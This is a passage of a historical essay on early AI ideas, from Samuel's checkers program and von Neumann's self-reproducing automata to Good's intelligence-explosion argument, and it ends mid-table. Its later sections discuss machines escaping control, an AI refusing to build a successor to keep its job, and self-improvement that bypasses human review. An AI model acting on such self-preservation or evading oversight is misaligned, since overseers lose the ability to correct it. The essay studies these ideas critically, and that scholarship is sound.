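The other method was generalisation, in which the program changed the weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha changed its own after each move. If looking further ahead showed that an earlier position had been better than its score, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had raised that score. Alpha also regularly replaced its least useful feature with one from the reserve list. When Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring system. After Alpha lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a style of play that small changes could not improve.

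In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play was erratic. Fairly good amateurs who played it between the 15th and 21st games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of the series it had become "a better-than-average player". Samuel found that spectacular moves were getting credit that belonged to the quiet moves before them. Turing's pleasure and pain keys would have run into the same problem. Samuel reduced it by comparing positions further apart, though he knew this could push the credit too far back. After this and other changes, Alpha won 18 games of a second series of 28, lost four and drew six. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

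Wiener told an audience in December 1959 that such programs showed "a marked superiority" over their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, up to twice Samuel's figure, perhaps because Wiener counted "working and indoctrination" as well as play. More importantly, both men were comparing the program with its author, who need not have been a strong player. Wiener went on to argue that the machines had escaped their maker's effective control, which Samuel later disputed in print.

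The program's improvement is still evidence against the objection. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features out of 38, even before setting their weights, and Samuel did not know which choice was good. The program could find a good one quickly because it rated each feature separately by its record, much as Ashby had recommended. Lovelace's wording even allows for this, since Samuel knew how to order the machine to adjust its weights in light of results, though he did not know how to order it to play better checkers than he did.

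Samuel still put a great deal into his checkers program. He wrote the list of features, and he found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have learned to play "a better and better give-away game".

### Programs that proved theorems

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon first described in a 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from a theorem towards axioms and earlier theorems, using rules of thumb to avoid trying everything. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell,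 Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than its inventors had expected. They wrote a short article with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

The logician Hao Wang was not impressed by the Logic Theorist, and wrote that his rivals had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) described a program that used no rules of thumb. It removed the logical connectives from a formula one by one until only simple statements remained, then checked whether the same statement appeared on both sides. To prove that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P", for instance, it is enough to prove that P implies "P or Q", which holds because P appears on both sides. On an IBM 704, the program proved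 more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in less than three minutes of proving time. The theorem about P and Q took about three seconds, including input and output, while the Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes on a different computer.

Wang's result weakens the Logic Theorist as evidence of machine insight, because a plain routine could settle every theorem of the kind the program had worked on. But the result does not support Lovelace's view. Wang wanted to find ways of "buying originality with plodding", and if plodding can yield a proof that nobody had thought of, the designer does not need to supply any originality.

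By 1962, I. J. Good thought the cliché that a computer does only what people program it to do was becoming less convincing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he cited an elegant machine proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. In a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, many textbook proofs draw a line from O to the base and compare the two halves. The machine's proof adds no line and compares triangle AOB with itself turned over, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal.

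Good did not name the program. According to Taylor & Francis, Herbert Gelernter had developed a program for elementary plane geometry in 1959. Good thought that some machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with, and this proof may well have been one of them, though Pappus of Alexandria had found it some sixteen centuries earlier.

### One task at a time

These programs refute the claim that a machine can never do better than its designer at anything that takes thought. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could do better at everything, because in each case the programmer could define success exactly, as a won game or a valid proof. Wang also wrote a program that had no such clear test. It generated logical formulas and was supposed to keep the interesting theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000 theorems.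 He found the result disappointing because his rules for recognising trivial theorems were too crude to catch most of them. Ashby had said that ideas are easy to generate but hard to select, and nobody knew how to tell Wang's program which theorems to select.

None of the programs could apply what it had learned to a different kind of problem, either. Good, who expected a great deal from machines, conceded that they had so far "not produced much really original 'thought'". Samuel explained that his own program worked because he had organised it in advance to learn certain specific things, and that somebody would have to reprogram it for every new use. He thought a general-purpose learner might come from randomly connected networks trained by reward and punishment, like the ones Turing had tried on paper, but the networks of the day were far too small. McCulloch had once compared the digital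 computer to the nervous system of a flatworm, and Samuel considered the random networks inferior to the worm's.

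## Von Neumann on machines that build more complex machines

Samuel's program taught itself to play better checkers, but it could not build another computer like the one it ran on. Between 1948 and 1953, John von Neumann worked out a design for a machine that could build machines more complex than itself. His design contradicts the belief that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, which even someone who accepts that machines can learn may hold.

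### The belief that building runs downhill

Von Neumann explained the belief that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as equipment to interpret the description and do the building. A therefore seems to need everything that B has and more, so complexity should decrease with each generation. Ordinary machine tools fit this pattern, because they are more complicated than the pieces they make.

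Living things do not fit the idea that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, since organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has, over long periods, produced complicated organisms from much simpler ones. Von Neumann returned to this conflict in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He said that anyone could come to find either conclusion obvious within a minute. He thought a gene might need only a few cues instead of a full description, since it works inside an organism that already exists. But this could not explain evolution, which started from simple things in lifeless surroundings. Since nobody understood organisms well enough to settle the question, he turned to machines, which people understand completely because they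 design them.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean an object's "potentiality to do things" rather than its intricacy, so the most complicated object is the one that can do the most difficult and involved things. He admitted that the concept was "vague, unscientific, and imperfect".

### A machine that builds from a description

Von Neumann took his method from Turing's universal machine, which can do the work of a machine twice its size if given a description of that machine on a tape. Turing's machine only prints marks, though, and von Neumann wanted one that could build machines like itself.

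Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container among an unlimited supply of elementary parts. The machine catches the parts it needs and joins them together. He wanted about a dozen kinds of part, because starting with parts as capable as whole organisms would mean assuming what he was trying to explain, while with parts as small as atoms he would get stuck on questions of physics.

Burks pieced together an early list of eight parts from the notes and memories of friends who heard von Neumann lecture in June 1948. Four of the parts handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to zero length when stimulated, a welding organ and a cutting organ. To join two girders, the machine contracts one muscle to pull their ends together and another to bring the welder to them. It then fires the welder and relaxes the muscles. A chain of girders can serve as a tape, on which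 a side piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. Von Neumann left fuel and energy for later.

The design has a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a controller (C). Let φ(X) stand for a tape that describes some machine X. The constructor follows the tape and builds X. The copier duplicates the tape. The controller switches the other two on in the right order, attaches the new tape to the new machine and cuts both loose. Together they do this:

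(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X).

X can be any machine, so it can be A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The product is the same as the original, so the machine has reproduced, although none of its three components can reproduce alone. In the 1949 version, the constructor uses up the tape it follows, so the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Burks noted that one extra copy of the tape would solve this.

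### Why the machine uses its description twice

Suppose that the constructor had to build the offspring's tape as well as its body. The tape would then have to describe itself. In a manuscript that he began in 1952, von Neumann worked out how much room a description takes when machines consist of square cells on a grid. A description of a rectangle of *N* cells lists one number for each cell and six for its size and position, with a punctuation mark after every number, so it fills at least

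(*N* + 6) + (*N* + 6) = 2*N* + 12 cells.

Describing a machine of 1,000 cells takes a tape of at least 2,012 cells. A tape that described both the machine and this first tape would have to cover 3,012 cells, so it would need at least 6,036 cells itself. Each further tape would be longer still, so no tape could contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann's tape describes only the constructor, copier and controller. The constructor follows the tape's instructions to build those three components, and the copier duplicates the tape mark by mark without interpreting it. The offspring therefore gets a tape even though the tape doesn't describe itself. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, compare the machine to a Lego kit that can both follow and copy its instruction manual, which is also built from Lego.

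The procedure may still look circular, since the machine seems to need a description of itself before it is complete. Von Neumann answered that he had defined the constructor, copier and controller to work with any tape. A designer can therefore finish them first, then write their description and attach it without changing them.

He also explained why the machine should copy from a description on tape instead of inspecting itself. In 1949 his reason was practical. A machine's parts connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already recorded, while a tape can be read from one end to the other. By 1952 he had a better reason. The copier would have to probe each cell of a working machine, which might set the machine off and change it, while a tape would stay inactive. He suspected that any general method of copying machines without a description would lead to logical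 paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

### The complexity threshold

A small change to the tape lets a machine produce something more complex than itself. Suppose that the tape also describes some further machine D:

Von Neumann described how a machine could build one more complex than itself. His machine has three parts: a constructor (A) that builds machines from descriptions, a copier (B) that duplicates descriptions, and a controller (C) that operates both. When given φ(A + B + C + D), the description of a machine with these three parts and an additional automaton D, it builds that machine and supplies it with a copy of the description: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). The new machine is more complex than the original because it also contains D.

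The offspring has a component that its parent lacked. But the growth stops there, because the next generation has the same tape and will also consist of A, B, C and D.

From examples like these von Neumann concluded that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build others as complex as itself or more so, and that with fewer it can build only simpler ones. In the Illinois lectures he said that above this critical size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others "of higher potentialities than itself". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, though he had no good estimate. The ENIAC, the largest computer he knew of, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his later grid design needed about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, but this figure can't be compared directly with his guess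 because a grid cell is a different unit from a girder or a muscle.

Von Neumann used "explosive" to mean that complexity could keep growing from one generation to the next, much as a chain reaction sustains itself above a critical mass. The word did not refer to speed. The condition "if properly arranged" is also important, because a heap of several million parts cannot build anything.

Von Neumann's design shows that a machine above the complexity threshold can avoid producing simpler offspring, but not that every machine below it must produce them. For that he relied on experience with machine tools, and in 1948 he said only that complication at low levels is "probably" degenerative. He also pointed out that the location of the threshold depends on the choice of parts. If the parts could already copy themselves, there might be no threshold at all.

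Part of the original belief also survives. Von Neumann noted that a fixed constructor can build a machine larger than itself only because it receives still larger instructions. The builder can be simpler than its product, but something must supply the product's description. Lovelace could have accepted the entire construction, since the machine does exactly what its tape specifies.

### What he proved and what he suggested

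The 1952 manuscript listed five questions about automata. Turing had already answered the one about which machines can perform every logical operation. Von Neumann promised to show that one machine can build another, that a single machine can build any other if it has the right description, and that a machine can reproduce itself. The last question was whether machines that build other machines could progress from simple types to complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He gave no comparable answer to this question because nobody had defined "efficiency" clearly enough.

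For the proofs he replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, a change inspired by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician. Each cell is in one of 29 states and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Shannon (1958) writes in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that von Neumann spent much of his last few years on the theory of automata. He left the design unfinished, but Burks completed it, and a simplified version ran on a computer in 1995. The result about self-reproduction is therefore secure, at least for a world in which raw material is always available and nothing wears out.

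Von Neumann's remarks about growing ability are less well supported. The added machine D could be a brilliant chess player or a thousand useless girders, and either would make the offspring more complex if complexity meant the number of parts. He preferred to think of complexity as the ability to do difficult things, which is closer to intelligence, but he had no way to measure it. He also thought it meaningless to call a machine good or bad without specifying its surroundings and the problems it has to deal with.

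The design also does nothing to make later machines better than earlier ones. Von Neumann considered random changes to single elements. A change in the constructor, copier or controller usually stops reproduction. A change in the tape appears in the next generation, which will be sterile if the change affects the description of those three components. If the change affects only the description of D, the offspring has a different machine, D′, and passes it on. D′ may be better or worse than D, and without some form of selection the worse versions will spread just as easily. Taylor and Dorin describe a talk from about 1867 in which the economist Alfred Marshall had included selection. He imagined machines that made slightly varying copies of themselves, so that those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and run longest.

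Even selection may not be enough to produce greater complexity. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian researcher, experimented with numbers that copied themselves along a row of squares. The number 3, for instance, copied itself three squares to the right, and −3 three squares to the left. When two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number went there instead, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their conditions, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

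Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. In 1953 he ran this version on the computer that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites, and they became better at surviving. When he later made them compete for space by playing a simple game, their play improved in some runs but not in others. The experiments do not refute von Neumann, because Barricelli's numbers could copy themselves from the start and were far simpler than von Neumann's machine. They show, however, that reproduction and inherited mutation can go on indefinitely without producing anything more complex.

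The physicist Freeman Dyson thought in 1979 that biology had largely confirmed von Neumann's ideas. In Dyson's view, evolution can continue indefinitely because organisms keep the same basic machinery and only modify and extend their genetic instructions. This is a good reason to think that complexity can grow without a fixed limit, but not a reason to expect it to grow in any particular case, and many organisms have stayed simple.

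Von Neumann did not expect rapid progress in computers soon. In 1949 he estimated that the human nervous system had a million times as many components as the large computers of the day, but that each computer component was about 5,000 times faster. That put the brain ahead by a factor of about 200, which he thought underestimated its lead. He thought engineers might already be near the limit of what they could build without a much better theory of information, but warned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

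lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the forum Less Wrong, judged that the "explosive" passage "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good later made famous. The two ideas do have the same shape, since in both each machine produces a better one. But Good's machine designs its successor, and gets better at designing as it becomes more intelligent. Von Neumann's machine follows a description that it did not write, and a more complex offspring is no better at writing the next one. A set of university lecture notes, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, puts his claim more accurately when it describes machines that reproduce "while possibly increasing their complexity".

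### McCulloch's learning constructor

The brain scientist Warren McCulloch came closer to Good's idea. In the discussion after the 1948 lecture, he said he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint. He complained that psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine".

In September 1952 McCulloch read *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York. Most of the paper concerns machines that could work out the rules of chess by playing against opponents who quit whenever the machine made an illegal move. Near the end he summarised von Neumann's design and added his own claim that such a machine, because it was "inherently capable of learning", "could make other machines better adapted to its environment".

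McCulloch's idea combines learning with construction, and a machine that improved its offspring in this way would not need lucky mutations. But von Neumann's constructor includes nothing that learns. Someone could add a computer with a learning program, but the offspring would benefit only if the parent rewrote their description to include what it had learned. McCulloch gave the idea a single sentence and did not explain how the parent would do this. Offspring could also be better adapted without being more intelligent, since even bacteria are well adapted.

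McCulloch was more interested in human origins than in the future of machines. Two colleagues had told him that the specification of a self-reproducing machine needed only about as much information as a large protein molecule could carry. He therefore suggested that man might be the product of evolving robots, "begotten of simpler robots, back to the primordial slime". If he was right, simple machines had already given rise to human intelligence, though over an enormous stretch of time and without a designer. He did not predict that machines would surpass people.

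### Ulam's recollection of a "singularity"

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to them.

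Ulam reported only that one sentence. He did not date the conversation or put the words in quotation marks, so "singularity" may have been Ulam's own term. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) shows that his first draft had the same wording. He sent that draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of von Neumann's institute, on 30 December 1957, saying he had written it in haste and asking for suggestions. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word".

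In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, even infinity. The metaphor therefore suggests an unpredictable future more than one in which some quantity becomes very large. Ulam used a related metaphor on the next page, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, but it cannot extend a function to an essential singularity.

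Ulam's sentence about the singularity mentions neither computers nor intelligence. In a passage on von Neumann's conversation and personality, it directly follows his worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". He was assuming that human minds would still set the priorities. Ulam discussed the theory of automata elsewhere in the obituary and did not connect it with the singularity. Von Neumann had other reasons to think technology might upend human life. He served on the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles, and after the Second World War he had considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

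In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised "singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary technological progress.

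## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Von Neumann's constructor could build a machine more complex than itself, but only from a description that somebody else had written. I. J. Good considered a machine intelligent enough to write the description. If such a machine could design a better one, and the better one could do the same, he expected machines to far surpass human intelligence. In 1965 he called this an "intelligence explosion". He had published three shorter texts on the subject since 1951, and did not mention an explosion in the first.

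### From self-programming to an explosion

The earliest text Good cited when he wrote about the explosion in the 1960s was a page of his own 1951 review, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, of the book by Hartree where Turing had found Lovelace's remark. In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) agreed with Hartree that it was an "exciting" question whether machines would ever think for themselves, which he took to mean handling symbols "in a non-predictable but useful manner". But he thought Hartree had missed that if a future machine could do this, one designed before 1948 presumably could too, because the difficulty lay in finding a suitable program. Such a machine might become "a modern oracle", and would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it "could do its own programming".

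The review describes only a threshold. It does not mention a second machine or make any claim about speed. Even the threshold is doubtful, since a machine might do its own programming badly.

Others were also thinking about machines that improve themselves. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence", and listed self-improvement as one of its seven topics. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", and that the question deserved further study. They did not discuss how fast a machine might improve or what would happen to people if it did.

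Good made this argument in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), was mostly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form its own concepts. Near the end, Good supposed that people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100,000,000. They could then set it to "designing an even better machine", and he thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so Good thought it important to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

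Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size". If so, people would go from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones in very little time. He therefore favoured efforts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers, because he expected this work to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

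Earlier in the lecture, Good had defined learning in a way that suggests how one machine could keep improving. By his definition, an organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience so that the procedure tends to get better. It needs a method for making these changes, which Good called a procedure of type II, and it could improve that method too, "and so on". Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the human cortex, but did not mention it when he discussed the intelligence explosion.

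In his 1962 essay, Good described how people might build the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms accounted for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, but after that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how they had built it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science", far faster than any before, would then follow.

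The timetable of evolution is weak evidence for this. It shows how long natural selection took over each stage, but engineers may find different stages hard. Newton's brain may well have differed only slightly from other brains, but nobody knew what the difference was, so no amount of money could have reproduced it.

The 1962 essay is also more doubtful than the later paper. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large, and this would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred two other explanations. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads may be as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. Neither limit would apply to a machine, and he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor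 added at the end of the essay that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the same is true of any science in which experiments are slow.

### The argument of 1965

The best-known version takes up three sentences near the start of a long paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, based it on talks he had given in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good published it in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes as follows:

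1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
5. Each better machine could design a better one in turn.
6. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
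7. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Designing machines clearly takes intellect, but it is less obvious that the first ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself. The reasoning must be that people designed the machine, and since it designs better than people do, it can design something better than itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person would have built it. Thousands of people might have worked on it for decades, with help from lesser computers. A machine could outdo every member of such a group and still not equal the group as a whole. Good's definition does require the machine to "far" surpass any person, which leaves some margin, and a number of identical machines could also work as a group.

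The proviso about docility, which later writers often left out when they quoted the passage, limits only the claim about the last invention, not the claim about the explosion. If the machine is not docile, machines still surpass people, and people still need to invent a way to control them. The proviso is also circular, because people could rely on the machine's answer about how to control it only if it was already willing to be controlled. Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings addressed the problem more directly, though he did not say how to do this.

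### Why build one, and whether it would build another

In August 1962 the computer expert B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

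He gave no reason for the figure of double. It resembles his earlier claim that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby, but Newton was not ultraintelligent, and going far beyond him might add much more to the cost. If the figure is even roughly right, Bowden's objection fails, because the usual method cannot produce an ultraintelligent brain at any price.

Good could also have replied that a machine might think faster. He expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as neurons. A machine with as many components as the brain, if it made full use of that speed, would do a year of ordinary human thinking in about 32 seconds. That might be very useful even if none of its thoughts were brilliant.

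The other difficulty came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. In 1962 Good had suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he added that it could acquire new equipment until it had gradually improved itself "out of all recognition".

This would remove the machine's motive for refusing, as long as it regarded the enlarged machine as itself, but it would also make control harder. People can study the design of a successor and decide not to build it, but they have no such opportunity when a machine adds to itself a little at a time. Good also assumed that larger machines would be better, which he had questioned in his note about brains too big to organise.

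### The machine Good expected

Most of the 1965 paper is about how the first ultraintelligent machine might work. Good needed only one successful design, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He gave no detailed plan, but his best guess was a very large network of artificial neurons working in parallel, with an ordinary computer and an information store attached.

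He argued for parallel working from a rough count. The human cortex has about five billion neurons. If a computer with a single fast component had to do the work of all of them in turn, an advantage of a million in speed would still leave it short by a factor of

5,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 5,000.

Von Neumann had compared brains with computers in the same way in 1949. Good treated the result as uncertain. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may do much of its work several times over, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

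Connecting so many artificial neurons would be difficult, and Good thought of giving each one a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the connection. He also thought money could make up for a lack of ingenuity. A well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be capable of ultraintelligence once educated, and a carelessly designed one with 10¹³ might be equally good.

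The machine's education would resemble a child's, as in Turing's proposal, and would rely partly on positive and negative reinforcement. Connection strengths would move up or down in fixed steps. A connection that had just helped to activate or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that had gone unused for some time would have a small chance of moving down. The chances had to be small because the network would otherwise change too fast to be useful. Good wanted to give the machine something like a body, perhaps with artificial limbs and senses of sight and touch, so that its human teacher could see what it was doing. The machine would also need to be very good at ordinary language, first so that the teacher could instruct it quickly and later so that it could instruct the teacher.

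He expected the early stages to be the hardest. He thought a baby's ability to become familiar with the world was more remarkable than anything the child learned afterwards. Most of the struggle to build an ultraintelligent machine would therefore be in reaching the intelligence of an ape. If he was right, people would not have long to prepare once a machine had reached that level.

To explain how such a network could think, Good modified a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a thought or a familiar word corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that stay active together for about half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more densely connected groups within an assembly. When the assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies remain active, typically for about ten seconds. The next thought then depends on the senses, the currently active assembly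 and the subassemblies still active from recent thoughts.

Good's example was a man who can recite hundreds of digits of π. In 3.14159265…, the first 1 leads to 4 and the second leads to 5, so the current digit alone does not determine the next. Suppose the man has one assembly for each of the ten digits, and the subassemblies of each die out one after another. The digits 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 leave behind a particular mixture of active subassemblies, which activates the assembly for 5. The method works as long as no run of six digits occurs twice.

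He estimated the size of an assembly by comparing the brain with a library's punched cards. Each index term has its own random pattern of holes, and the patterns for all of a document's terms overlap on one card. A card can carry the greatest variety of patterns when half of its positions have holes. If 20 terms fill half of the card, and each takes up a fraction *v* of it, then

(1 − *v*)²⁰ = 1/2, so *v* ≈ 0.034.

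By analogy, each assembly would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, and each neuron would belong to many assemblies. Good took the number 20 from the game of twenty questions and said the result was "not much better than a guess".

Shared subassemblies would also link thoughts. A person can see that "ferry" goes with "fare", just as "bus" does, without having met "ferry" and "fare" together. Good supposed that thoughts with many subassemblies in common tend to form a new assembly that stands for all of them, in this case "vehicle". Since most of this would happen unconsciously, the new idea would feel like a flash of inspiration. He thought that making sure the machine could do the same was one of the most vital problems in its design.

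Good also used the theory to explain what meaning is for. Suppose that people could express every proposition in 100 ways. A brain that stored each wording separately would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings to link two propositions, while a brain that stored the meanings would need only one. Good concluded that meaning reduces the storage needed for propositions by a factor of about 100, and for the links between them by a factor of about 10,000, though he said the figure of 100 was a pure guess. An ultraintelligent machine would need the same savings. Its designers would not have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first, because the network might learn to handle meaning through reinforcement, as a child does.

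Good had no experiment to show that such a network would learn anything, and he said that the work ahead would be laborious and expensive. The details matter little to his argument, since any design that worked would start the explosion. But the general plan does raise a problem for the argument. He expected people to find the right settings for the network by trial and error, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", so they could succeed without fully understanding why the machine was intelligent. The machine would then have to find this out before it could improve on their work, or go through a good deal of trial and error of its own.

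### What the machine would be worth

Since the first ultraintelligent machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate whether it would be worth the money. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good turned this sum into a unit, the keynes. The machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Good thought a megakeynes, or a million keyneses, might not be extravagant because the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, though it might also make the human race redundant.

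Simulating all ten billion neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time this was $280 million, enough for 28 million neurons, or fewer than three in every thousand. Until somebody built the machine, he expected the best intellectual results to come from people working very closely with computers, and he thought their successes would probably encourage large grants for further work.

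The project breaks even when its chance of success, *p*, multiplied by the value of the machine equals the money spent. A megakeynes is £10¹⁷ and a millikeynes is £10⁸, so

*p* × 10¹⁷ = 10⁸, and *p* = 10⁻⁹.

One chance in a billion would therefore be enough. An online transcription of the paper gives Good's own figure as "108", with a note to check the superscript. The exponent must have been negative, because a probability cannot be greater than 1. If it was −8, Good's figure was ten times higher than his other figures require. If the 8 is a misreading of a 9, his figure matches them exactly.

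This calculation leaves out the uncertain sign. Suppose that a successful machine has a probability *q* of being worth a megakeynes and otherwise does a megakeynes of harm. Its average value is then 2*q* − 1 megakeyneses, and the break-even chance becomes

*p* = 10⁻⁹ / (2*q* − 1).

With *q* at 75%, the project needs only a two-in-a-billion chance of success to justify its cost, and with *q* at 51% it needs fifty in a billion. With *q* at 50% or less, the project is not worth any money, however likely it is to succeed. On Good's figures, the cost hardly matters, and the project's worth depends almost entirely on whether the machine is more likely to help than to harm, but he did not estimate *q*.

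A promoter could also use this method to justify almost any scheme for an ultraintelligent machine, because nobody can tell a project with one chance in a billion of success from one with one chance in a trillion.

### Whether better designs lead to an explosion

Even if every machine can design a better one, it does not follow that there will be an explosion. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more able than the one before. After 50 generations, ability has grown by a factor of

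1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

Now suppose that the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. Good's premises are still true, and every machine still designs a better one, but ability never rises above about 1.21 times its starting level.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who analysed the argument in 2010, identified the assumption that separates them. In a 2012 reply to his critics, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called it the "proportionality thesis". This is the claim that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

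Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can design a machine that scores 110. If each later gain is equal in points, that machine can design one that scores 120, and the 50th generation reaches 600. If the gains are equal in percentage, the 50th generation reaches about 11,700. The gains do not diminish in either case, but no existing scale of intelligence can distinguish 600 from 11,700. The thesis of equal gains also depends on how hard it is to design better machines, which cannot be determined from Good's definition. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a more intelligent designer may gain less than its predecessor did.

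Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treated this as a question about investment. A machine can use its intelligence to gain more intelligence, by finding better methods or obtaining faster computers, and he asked how large the returns are. He introduced the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, though he warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to *k* new ones. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. On 2 December *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. By then the number had doubled about 14 times, growing some 16,000-fold.

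The growth was slow enough to control because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between generations therefore matters as well as the size of the gain. The same is true of machines that design machines. Suppose again that each generation brings a gain of 10%, and that the first takes a year:

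| Time each generation takes | Time to a 117-fold gain |
|---|---|
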